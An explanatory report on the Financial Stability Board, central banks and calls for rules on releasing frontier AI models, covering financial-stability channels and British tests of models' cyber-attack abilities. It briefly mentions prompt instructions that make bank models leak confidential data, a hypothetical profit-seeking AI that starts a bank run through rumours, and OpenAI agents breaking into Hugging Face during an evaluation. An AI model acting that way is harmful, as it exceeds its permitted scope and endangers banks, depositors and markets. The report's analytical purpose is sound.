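# The Financial Stability Board, central banks and the call for common rules on releasing frontier AI models

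## What the Financial Stability Board and central banks can do

The G20, a group of the world's largest economies, coordinates financial regulation through the Financial Stability Board (FSB). In August 2026 the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, asked governments to support the safe and responsible release of the most capable AI models. In a letter that the FSB (2026) published before G20 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Asheville, North Carolina, he said the most immediate concern was the effect of such models on cyber risk.

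Bailey is also Governor of the Bank of England, but neither office gives him the power to stop an AI company from releasing a model. Financial authorities can give orders to banks, operators of interbank payment systems and, in some places, suppliers that banks depend on. A financial regulator that wants rules on releasing AI models has to ask a government for them.

### Terms

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one firm, market or supplier spreads and disrupts the whole financial system. A bank's losses on bad loans become a systemic problem if its failure leaves other banks unpaid, or if depositors elsewhere panic and withdraw their savings. A cyber attack can also spread trouble because many banks run the same software and rent computing power from the same few companies, so a single flaw can expose many of them in the same week. According to the summary that the FSB (2026) posted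 with the letter, Bailey argues that frontier AI may change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk, and that this could undermine confidence across the whole system.

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An unchanged model can lose that status as more capable ones appear, so a rule that lists particular models soon covers the wrong ones. The glossary in the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft set of recommendations to financial firms, has entries for large language models and open-source models but not for frontier models.

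Release means making a model available to people outside the company that developed it, whether a few chosen customers or the general public. Deployment means putting the model to work, as a bank does when it connects one to its fraud checks. Bailey's letter asks for safety in both. A bank supervisor can question a bank about how it deploys a model, but usually has no standing with the developer that releases it.

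An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, anyone can download and run. When a model reaches users as a service on the developer's own computers, the developer can watch for misuse, refuse a customer or withdraw the model altogether. Those options end once the parameters are public. (Open-source is a different term. In the FSB's glossary it means that the full training code is public, and in some cases the training data or a description of it.)

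### Who belongs to the FSB and how it decides

The leaders of the G20 set up the FSB in April 2009, after the 2008 financial crisis. It replaced the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors had created in 1999. Under its *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), the FSB looks for weaknesses in the global financial system and coordinates the national authorities and specialist committees that write financial rules. It also presses its members to carry out what they have agreed.

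The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has 70 member institutions (FSB, 2026). Most are finance ministries, central banks and market regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions and from the European Union. The others are international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for banks. The American members are the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the Chinese members are the finance ministry, the central bank and the financial regulator (FSB, 2025). The two countries with the leading AI developers therefore both have seats, but they are held by financial authorities, and no science ministries or security agencies are members. The European Commission is an unusual member because it also enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models.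 Russia remains on the membership list, though its authorities have agreed to stay away from meetings for now.

Only the Plenary, where all the members meet, can adopt an FSB standard, and it decides by consensus. The chair convenes the Plenary and speaks for the FSB in public, so the chair can raise a subject with ministers by letter but needs the members' agreement to turn it into a standard.

Under Article 10 of its Articles of Association, the FSB's policy decisions are not binding and create no legal rights or obligations, and a member can recuse itself from any that conflict with its law or policy. Under Article 3, FSB decisions cannot override national law, and any member may leave at any time. The FSB describes its method as "moral suasion and peer pressure".

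The FSB has a small secretariat in Basel of up to 40 people, most of them on loan from member authorities, according to its *Organisational Structure and Governance*. The secretariat's work cost 15.2 million Swiss francs in the year to March 2026, and about nine-tenths of that went on staff. Nearly all the money came from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks and houses the secretariat. An organisation of this size can compare national rules and draft documents, but it cannot examine frontier models for dangerous abilities and would have to take that evidence from its members or from specialist institutes.

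### From an international standard to a national rule

Suppose bank supervisors want every large bank to show that it can restore its payment systems within a set number of hours after a cyber attack. Inside the FSB, one committee looks for weaknesses in the financial system and another works out what regulators might do about them. The FSB writes standards itself only where no other body covers the subject or where the subject cuts across several parts of finance. Because this proposal concerns banks, the Basel Committee would probably draft it. That committee has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a page from the Polish financial supervisor, KNF. It also decides by consensus, so a country that dislikes the proposal can delay it at the drafting stage, before the public has seen it.

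It can also argue for a less binding kind of document. Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, members are supposed to implement standards in full. Guidelines add advice on how to do so. Sound practices generally describe what banks and supervisors already do, and the Committee only encourages members to compare them with their own practices. The FSB also called its June 2026 draft on AI "sound practices" and stated that they were not meant to establish an international standard.

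If the Committee keeps the recovery rule as a standard, it must publish a draft for public comment, normally for 90 days. Banks can use that time to ask for longer deadlines or exemptions, and the Committee can revise the draft in response. Approval again requires consensus, so the rule's supporters may have to soften "within four hours" to "promptly" to get every member to agree. For major decisions, the Committee also seeks the endorsement of its oversight body, a group of central bank governors and heads of supervision.

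The Basel Committee's standards have no legal force. The Committee expects each jurisdiction to write them into its own law or regulation by a common deadline, but national institutions control the pace. In some countries the supervisor may be able to issue the rule under existing powers, but others need a new law, which an election can delay for a long time. The content can also vary. The standards are minimum requirements, so a country may go further. Where a country cannot avoid departing from the text, the Committee asks it to seek the greatest possible equivalence, which leaves room for argument about what counts as equivalent.

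A bank can be in breach only once the national rule takes effect. The supervisor then examines the bank and can require changes, but supervisors with identical rules may still differ in how often they inspect and what they accept as proof that payments would resume in time.

Members of the FSB commit to implementing international financial standards and to undergoing peer review, in which other countries, working through the FSB, examine how far they have put agreed standards into national rules. The FSB reports on which members have kept these commitments, but its Charter sets no penalty for those that have not. In remarks on the FSB's annual report, Bailey acknowledged that implementation of the reforms agreed after the 2008 crisis had slowed.

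A standard on the release of AI models would face each of these obstacles, and most of the officials who agreed to it would also lack the power to apply it. Bank supervisors can apply the rule on payment systems themselves. If the same officials agreed in Basel on what an AI developer must test before release, most of them would have to persuade another ministry, or a parliament, to act on an agreement it had no part in making.

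### Whom financial authorities can give orders to

A supervisor is a public authority that oversees particular financial firms and can require them to change. It can, for example, press a bank to install security updates faster, rehearse its response to an attack or limit the use of an AI model in decisions about loans. Many central banks also oversee market infrastructure, meaning payment systems and clearing houses. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade and completes it if one side fails. Much of this work concerns operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep essential services running, or restore them quickly, when its systems fail.

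Power over suppliers is newer. A critical third party is an outside supplier, such as a cloud company, whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The United Kingdom created a regime for such companies in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, and the regulators' rules came into force in January 2025. The rules apply only to companies that the government has named. *Government announces first CTP designations* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026) explains that the Treasury chooses them after consulting the regulators and the companies. In July 2026 the Treasury named the first four, which were subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the total had reached nine by mid-November.

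The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly oversee these suppliers. They can require a supplier to test itself against disaster scenarios, report incidents, assess its own compliance and undergo a review by outside specialists, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. The European Union has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act. European authorities had named 19 suppliers by July 2026, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*.

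The British powers cover only the services that a supplier provides to the financial sector, as National Law Review notes. British financial regulators can oversee the systems that Google's cloud subsidiary rents to British banks, but they have no legal power over the decision to release a new Gemini model to the public. The House of Commons Treasury Committee has raised the possibility of naming an AI developer as a critical third party, with the failure of a major provider in mind, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026). Designation would extend the regulators' powers only slightly. They could ask the developer how it would keep serving banks through an outage but, on the same reading of the regime, would gain no say over whether it trains a more capable model or who else may use it.

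Supervisors could influence developers indirectly by telling banks not to use a model until its developer has tested it in some agreed way. A developer that values banks as customers might go along. This would help with the risks of banks' own use of AI, but it would do little about the danger that Bailey put first, because a criminal who uses a model to break into a bank gets it from the developer or downloads it, regardless of what supervisors tell the bank. Supervisors can make banks harder to attack and quicker to recover, but access to the model is up to the developer and any government or AI regulator with power over it. Many countries have not yet written rules on this, a gap that Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* noted in its account of the letter.

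| Actor | Power | Target |
|---|---|---|
| FSB | Agrees non-binding standards and reviews how members apply them | Member countries and jurisdictions |
| Basel Committee | Sets minimum standards without legal force | National bank supervisors |
| Central banks and supervisors | Apply binding rules, inspect firms and require changes | Banks and market infrastructure |
| UK Treasury | Decides which suppliers count as critical | Suppliers to British finance |
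| UK financial regulators | Require tests and incident reports, and enforce rules | Named suppliers, for their services to finance |
| Governments and AI regulators, where the law allows | Set conditions on training or release | AI developers |

The FSB's Charter allows it to develop its own standards where a regulatory gap threatens financial stability and no other standard-setting body covers the area. The absence of rules on frontier models could count as such a gap, but the Charter defines the FSB's field as financial sector policy, and most of the members who would have to carry out the standard have no power over AI developers. In August the FSB committed only to looking at what steps it could take "within its mandate and expertise".

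## 2017 to 2025: AI as a technology that banks adopt

When Bailey wrote to the G20 in August 2026, the FSB had been studying AI for nine years, mostly as something that banks, insurers and fund managers buy and use. Its first assessment, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services* (2017), came out five years before ChatGPT. AI in finance then mostly meant machine learning, in which programs find patterns in past data and use them to score a loan applicant, flag a suspicious transfer or time a trade. Hardly any figures on its use existed, so the FSB described possible dangers without estimating their size.

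Banks were trying out large language models, which generate text and computer code, by the time the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The FSB now singled out four weaknesses that AI could turn into systemic risk: dependence on a few suppliers, markets that move together, cyber attacks and poor control of models. South Africa, which held the G20 presidency in 2025, then asked how authorities could keep track of these weaknesses, and the FSB responded with *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025).

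### Dependence on a few suppliers

Few banks can afford to train a large language model, so most use one that somebody else has trained. The model often runs on a cloud company's computers, which need specialised chips from a handful of makers. *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Bank for International Settlements' summary of the 2024 assessment, lists lower costs and the desire to stay competitive among banks' reasons to adopt AI quickly.

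If a bank screens payments for fraud with a rented AI model and the supplier's service fails, the bank can switch to a substitute, check payments by hand, hold them or let them through unchecked. One bank can probably cope with an outage of a few hours. If dozens rent the same model, they may all start holding payments at once, and firms that were counting on the money may be unable to pay others. In 2017 the Financial Stability Board warned that the insolvency or breakdown of one major AI provider could disrupt many institutions at the same time. In 2024 it added that the size of the danger would depend on how far banks used AI for essential work and how easily they could replace a supplier. It also accepted that working closely with one provider can sometimes make a bank more resilient.

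Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. Ten suppliers with 10 per cent each give an index of 1,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Three suppliers with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent give 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800.

Even that figure can be too low. If the two larger model suppliers both run on one cloud company's computers and the smallest runs on another's, the cloud companies' shares are 80 and 20 per cent and the index is 6,800. A bank that rents from both larger suppliers thinks it has a backup, but one outage at their shared cloud company would cut off both. The Financial Stability Board calls a supplier's own suppliers "nth-party" providers, and in 2025 it described reliance on them as one of the hardest areas to assess.

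The FSB's case study of the supply chain for generative AI used a framework from a Bank for International Settlements paper by Gambacorta and Shreeti. The chain has five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and the applications that people use. The FSB judged the market for specialised chips the most concentrated. Concentration in data can increase over time, because a company with many users collects more data, which it uses to improve its service and attract more users. Some companies sell at several layers and set prices or conditions that discourage customers from mixing their products with a rival's.

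Open-weight models make a bank less dependent on the developer, because the bank can keep using them even if the developer goes out of business. The FSB thought that cheaper open-weight models, such as R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, might reduce the dominance of the large suppliers, although proprietary models were still more widely used in mid-2025.

### Markets that move together

The second worry was that trading programs would become more alike. If machine learning made some traders richer, others would copy them. In a falling market, similar programs could react to the same signal by selling the same assets, which would lower prices and set off more selling. The Financial Stability Board warned in 2017 that a shock could hit hundreds or thousands of legally separate firms "as if it were a single node".

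Traders could make this worse by being cautious. If they no longer understood what their programs were doing, they might all switch them off at the same time and then each wait for the others to restart first, leaving the market short of buyers and sellers.

Language models gave firms more ways to end up making similar decisions. In its 2024 assessment, the Financial Stability Board noted that many of these models are trained partly on the same collections of web pages, and that developers often keep their training data secret. Two fund managers could therefore depend on the same source without knowing it. Lenders and insurers with similar models might also misjudge the same customers. Similar models could also speed up a bank run if companies' treasury software moved deposits as soon as bad news appeared.

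The FSB saw no sign of such herding in 2017, and in 2025 it still found little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations affected market outcomes. It did cite a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that trading volumes, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices were associated with ChatGPT outages. This suggests that some investors rely on the tool, but not that it makes them trade in the same direction. AI could even make markets more varied if it helped firms build their own strategies. Exchanges can also halt trading when prices swing too far, whatever the cause.

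Using different models may protect markets less than it seems to. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of this forum, which the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) co-chair, discussed how failures could happen at the same time even at firms that use different models. Autonomous systems act fast and may depend on the same outside services, which would give an attacker one way into many firms. Members also noted that suppliers often change their products at short notice. A bank can therefore be running a slightly different model soon after it tests one.

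### Cyber attacks

The FSB expected generative AI to help criminals write convincing emails, imitate voices and develop malicious software, which could let people with little skill attempt attacks that had been beyond them. Its 2024 assessment cited research in which language models hacked websites without human help.

Banks' own AI systems also give criminals more to attack. An attacker can tamper with the data a model learns from, or give the model instructions that cause it to reveal confidential information.

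An attack threatens the whole system when it stops a service that has no ready substitute, such as a clearing house, or when it makes customers of other banks doubt that their own balances are correct. If those customers start withdrawing money, their banks may have to sell assets quickly and at a loss.

Defenders can also use AI, for example to spot unusual activity on a network or examine suspicious code. In one survey, most central bank cyber experts expected generative AI to bring more security benefits than risks. The Financial Stability Board was less confident about the short run, because it expected banks to adopt the new tools cautiously and criminals not to observe the same limits. In comparing how soon each side would adopt the tools, the Board assumed that both had access to them.

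### Models that nobody can check

Banks have long had rules for model risk, the chance of losses from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. Typically, people who did not build the model check its data and logic and compare its predictions with actual outcomes.

Language models make each of these checks harder. The developer may not disclose the training data. The output is usually free text, which makes an error rate hard to calculate, and it can sound confident when it is false. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants from banks, at meetings held in late 2025, thought their traditional way of validating models would not last as generative and agentic AI spread. (Agentic systems carry out long tasks with little supervision.) Some wanted to put more weight on testing a system's results and limiting what it may do.

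A faulty model at one lender harms that lender, but if many lenders rely on models trained only on data from calm years, they may all underestimate how many borrowers will default in a recession and discover their losses at the same time. The FSB thought significant errors might be more likely in a crisis, when staff who cannot explain a model would also struggle to correct it quickly.

Outside its four main channels, the FSB considered AI systems that pursue a goal in ways their owners did not intend. A program told to maximise profit could bet against a bank's shares and then spread rumours to start a run on it. This case was hypothetical, but in May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, probably made with AI, appeared to unsettle the stock market briefly.

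### How to measure any of it

In 2025 the Financial Stability Board offered authorities a choice of indicators for monitoring AI use. Direct indicators measure that use itself, for instance with a list of every AI system in a bank, sorted by activity, type and importance. Proxy indicators, such as patents, job advertisements, technology spending or mentions of AI in annual reports, replace data that are missing or expensive.

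Proxy measures of AI adoption are cheap to collect and often recent, but they can mislead. The largest American banks filed more than 1,400 AI patent applications in ten years, which shows that they are interested in AI but not whether their payment systems depend on it. The US Census Bureau publishes survey results on AI use every two weeks, but its coverage of the largest financial institutions is uneven.

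| Weakness | Example of an indicator | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier dependence | Number of critical AI services that rely on one provider | Usually depends on firms' own view of what is critical |
| Markets moving together | Number of firms using the same pre-trained model | Does not show any effect on prices |
| Cyber attacks | Number of AI-related attacks on financial firms | General incident reports may not identify the role of AI |
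| Weak model governance | Number of faults that supervisors find in firms' control of AI models | Can rise simply because supervisors look harder |

The FSB could suggest only proxies for markets moving together. No direct measure of how trading models interact was available, and few authorities collected any data on this.

A survey of its members revealed the other gaps. It drew 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half of the respondents collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. Definitions of AI differed among the authorities and among the firms they asked. Some firms described a bought model that they had modified as a third-party system, while others called it their own. Many of the authorities' surveys were voluntary, so the firms that answered may not have been typical. Few authorities had tried to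 find out which AI services were critical, and there was little sign that any had examined in depth how easily a bank could replace one. That last gap matters because an index of 3,800 is much less worrying if customers can switch suppliers quickly.

The surveys generally did not include AI suppliers. Most authorities planned to collect more data, but those the FSB interviewed preferred to rely on existing rules that apply to any technology unless AI-specific rules became necessary. Slides by a member of the FSB secretariat described adoption in November 2025 as growing but "not yet transformational" (Oezcan, 2025).

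### What British firms reported in 2026

The United Kingdom has some of the best public data on AI use in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the FCA, found that 75 per cent of firms were using AI, up from 58 per cent in 2022. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reported that the survey covered 118 firms and that nearly half of those using AI said they only partly understood it.

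The Bank of England published the next edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 respondents, 86 per cent used AI. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises care in comparing the two editions, because the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed. Most of the detailed findings come from only the 105 firms that answered the full survey, and they do not represent the whole sector.

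Generative AI made up 56 per cent of the AI systems that firms reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Large firms were well ahead, with the top ten respondents accounting for 62 per cent of the systems that firms rated as highly important to their business. About 80 per cent of respondents had deployed AI agents, but only 2 per cent had given any of them broad autonomy. Fewer than 10 per cent had deployed, or planned to deploy, agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

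Firms had come to depend more on outside suppliers, which provided 39 per cent of their AI systems, up from a third in 2024, and 53 per cent of the highly important ones. The three largest cloud and computing companies accounted for 79 per cent of supplier relationships, and the three largest sellers of access to models for 54 per cent. These are shares of relationships, not spending, so they may understate or overstate how much business an outage would stop. Firms described many of their cloud suppliers as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them.

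These figures are consistent with the Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, in which the Bank told Parliament earlier in the year that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms deployed more advanced AI. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

### Developers and the release of models

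The FSB addressed its 2024 and 2025 recommendations to financial authorities and the international bodies that coordinate them. It encouraged authorities to talk to AI firms to keep up with the technology, but it did not propose what developers should test before release, who should get access first or whom developers should tell if a model proved dangerous.

In a footnote to its 2024 assessment, the FSB noted that competitive open models could reduce concentration while increasing some cyber risks. A bank can rely less on its suppliers if it can download a capable model, but criminals can download the same model. The FSB did not ask who should weigh these effects against each other before a developer publishes a model.

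In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the British authorities' "wait-and-see" approach, but it did not address this gap either. It complained that the government, the Bank and the FCA were doing too little about AI in financial services (Deschamps Marquis, 2026, *The UK Treasury Committee Disagrees With Regulators’ Approach To Artificial Intelligence*).

Bailey gave AI one paragraph near the end of his October 2025 letter to the G20, after cross-border payments and crypto-assets (Financial Stability Board, 2025). He wrote that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI and promised that the FSB would continue to follow developments and fill gaps in the data. He did not ask governments to act on how developers release their models.

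## April to July 2026: AI models that can attack software

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model that it decided not to release to the public. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), only a few large companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, got access at first. They would use Mythos to secure important software before similar models became available, under a programme named Project Glasswing.

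Later in April OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-5.5, and British tests soon showed that it, like Mythos, could attack software. Financial regulators had until then focused mostly on banks' own use of AI. Now they also had to consider how criminals could use AI against banks, even those that didn't use it themselves.

### What the British tests measured

Much of the evidence that regulators cited came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities. In its simpler exercises, testers hide text in a computer system and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

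Each of those tasks tests one skill, whereas a real break-in can take dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

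Mythos Preview failed on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems. AISI then received a newer version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good, the newer one would still finish that far ahead of the older one on The Last Ones nearly a fifth of the time by chance. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that network before.

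AISI also estimates the length of task that each model can complete alone 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, the length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for the best models, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the slower rate and 5.9 at the faster one.

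Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were ahead of both trends, though AISI could not tell whether they were the start of a faster trend or a one-off jump. AISI's tests had also become too easy to measure the two models well. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also cites an exercise in working out how an unfamiliar program operates. GPT-5.5 finished it in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while a human expert needed about 12 hours.

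The simulated networks were easy targets, however, because the model began with access, nobody was defending them, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but could not say whether it would succeed against strong defences. Some cybersecurity experts told Reuters that fears of unrestrained hacking with Mythos were overstated. The tests were too limited to show whether those experts were right. In July, however, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation.

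Newer models soon replaced the ones tested. Bailey told MPs on 14 July that something more powerful replaces such a model after only two or three months, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Anthropic had introduced Mythos 5 by June and followed it with Mythos 5.2 in November. By then, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's spring figures are best read as a minimum for what the leading models can do now.

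### The first meetings

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of several large banks at the Treasury in Washington on 7 April, the day of Anthropic's announcement. Bloomberg reported that they had called in the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, among others. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend. Regulators classify all the invited banks as systemically important.

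Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, but White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Hassett also said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model's public release until officials had "figured everything out". The Bank of Canada met Canada's major banks three days later.

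By 12 April, the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury were discussing Mythos with the National Cyber Security Centre, according to a Financial Times story that Reuters (2026) relayed. The Bank already had a forum for such matters, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which it co-chairs with the trade body UK Finance. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) listed the Treasury, the FCA and the cyber centre among those due to attend the group's next meetings.

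The group met on 22 April and announced that the industry was "prepared" for the new models, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). Most of the British banks concerned had not been able to try Mythos on their own systems, so the claim is hard to judge. Bailey had said that month that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open".

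Eurozone authorities had the same difficulty. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, urged the EU in late April to demand access to Mythos. Finance ministers discussed the issue in Brussels on 4 May, where Spain's economy minister, Carlos Cuerpo, said Europe had to make sure its companies could use such models, according to The Star's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences* (2026). The Next Web reported that the European Central Bank (ECB) held calls with banks' chief risk officers and began collecting information on their preparations. The ECB summoned the banks it supervises in the week of 25 May, according to ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026).

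Anthropic also voluntarily agreed in May to brief the FSB on the threats Mythos could pose to banks, with Bailey representing the Board, according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026).

### The British statement and the FSB's June meeting

The Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on 15 May. The version published by the FCA tells banks, insurers and market infrastructures that current frontier models can already do better cyber work than a skilled practitioner, and do it faster and more cheaply. AISI had been more careful, and had found that performance varied widely between tasks. The statement is still a fair guide to how seriously the authorities took the matter by then.

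The authorities wanted boards to understand the risk well enough to direct spending, particularly on old systems that suppliers no longer support. They said firms should be able to find, rank and repair more flaws in less time, automating part of the work if necessary, and be ready to do the same when a supplier reports a flaw. They also asked for tight control over who can enter a firm's systems and for quick recovery after an attack. They suggested that firms consider AI-enabled defences and check whether they had suitable insurance.

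According to a footnote, none of this was meant to set new expectations. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) nevertheless read the statement as a clear signal of how the FCA would apply its existing rules. The statement did not ask the companies that develop the models to do anything.

When the FSB's Plenary met in London on 1 June, members named the conflict in the Middle East and the appearance of powerful frontier models as new developments that had complicated the outlook for financial stability. Such models may sharply increase cyber risks, according to the press release issued after the meeting (FSB, 2026). Members thought patching (installing updates that close known security flaws) was important, but warned that it "may add to problems if rushed or poorly executed".

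### From a software flaw to a loss of confidence

The Bank of England has explained how such problems could spread. Its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole British financial system, devoted a chapter of the *Financial Stability Report* of 7 July to frontier AI. Two days later, Bailey (2026) covered many of the same points in a letter to Dame Meg Hillier, the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, who had asked about the risks.

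Frontier models can speed up the discovery of software flaws. By 22 May Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, and had reported 1,596 of them to the people who maintain it. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, around 20 times its normal rate. The security company Palo Alto Networks usually publishes fewer than five vulnerabilities a month, but in May it published 26, most of which it had found with frontier models. These were all defensive uses, but a criminal with the same model could look for the same flaws.

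Repairing a software flaw takes longer than finding one. Someone at the bank has to confirm that the flaw is real, judge how serious it is and work out which systems contain it. The bank or its supplier then has to write a fix, test it and install it without interrupting services. Old technology and long approval procedures slow this down. An attacker needs only one flaw that the bank has missed. If AI speeds up attacks while the bank's procedures take as long as before, the bank is exposed for longer.

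A bank can respond by patching faster, but every update risks breaking a working system. Suppose, for illustration, that one update in 1,000 causes an outage. A bank that installs five updates a month has a 6 per cent chance of at least one outage in a year. At 26 a month, the chance is 27 per cent. If staff also skip some testing and the failure rate doubles to one in 500, the chance rises to 46 per cent.

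Bailey told Hillier that the extra burden of checking and patching could become a source of systemic risk even without malicious use. Nathanaël Benjamin, the Bank's executive director for financial stability strategy and risk, told her committee on 14 July that software upgrades bring a greater risk of internal disruption.

Shared suppliers and software make it much more likely that many banks will have outages at once. If 20 banks each had a 1 per cent chance of an outage in a given month, and the outages were independent, the chance of exactly five banks having outages in the same month would be 15,504 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99¹⁵, or about 1.3 in a million. Here 15,504 is the number of ways to choose five banks out of 20. The chance of five or more banks having outages would be about 1.4 in a million.

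If ten of those banks depend on one supplier with a 1 per cent chance of failing, and its failure takes down all ten, the chance that five or more banks fail together rises to about 1 in 100, roughly 7,000 times as high. If the supplier is the only source of outages at those ten banks, each still has a 1 per cent chance of an outage, and the average number of outages stays the same. A supervisor who examined the banks one at a time could not tell the two cases apart.

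The example is crude, because some banks would have a backup. But even if each of the ten banks had a 50% chance of staying open when the supplier failed, five or more would still go down together about once every 160 months.

A supplier in difficulty may not have enough staff to help all its customers at once. It may also shut down a healthy service as a precaution, which has the same immediate effect on the banks as an attack. The Bank of England was particularly concerned about smaller shared suppliers, common software, and the telecoms and energy companies that banks also depend on. The disruption could then spread to payments, trading and settlement.

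The last step is a loss of confidence in the wider financial system. The Bank thought severe incidents could cause this, especially if their scale was hard to judge at the time.

The Financial Policy Committee was unsure how far this would go, so it described three scenarios. In the mildest, defenders keep ahead of attackers, and the main downside is a permanent increase in patching. In the middle scenario, large banks defend themselves well, but problems still reach them through shared suppliers. In the worst, models improve quickly, criminals get hold of them and firms adapt too slowly. Known but unrepaired flaws then accumulate, and attackers can use the same flaw against many firms. The Committee expected substantially more patching in all three scenarios, and therefore more mistakes.

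In a Bank survey conducted before Mythos was announced, 82 per cent of industry respondents put cyber attacks among their top five risks to the British financial system. The Bank now questioned whether firms' existing recovery plans were good enough. It was considering whether the most important systems should have a substitute that can provide a minimum service, or whether firms should be able to rebuild them from bare machines in an isolated environment. In his letter, Bailey also called for more international cooperation, but neither he nor the Committee proposed a rule on what developers must do before releasing a model.

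### Which banks could use the models

In the heading of its chapter on frontier AI, the report attributed the increase in risk to both advances in AI and "differing access to AI capabilities". A bank that can run the strongest model on its own software may find a flaw before a criminal does. Michael Theurer of the Bundesbank said that banks without access to Mythos could not test which of their vulnerabilities it could find, according to it-daily's *Banks worried*.

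American banks got access first. JPMorgan Chase belonged to Project Glasswing from the start, and other Wall Street banks had begun internal tests by 13 April. On 16 April, Anthropic's head for the UK, Pip White, said British financial institutions would get the model within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). They were still waiting on 29 May. Bailey said the matter had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration" and that Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis (Milliken, 2026, *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*).

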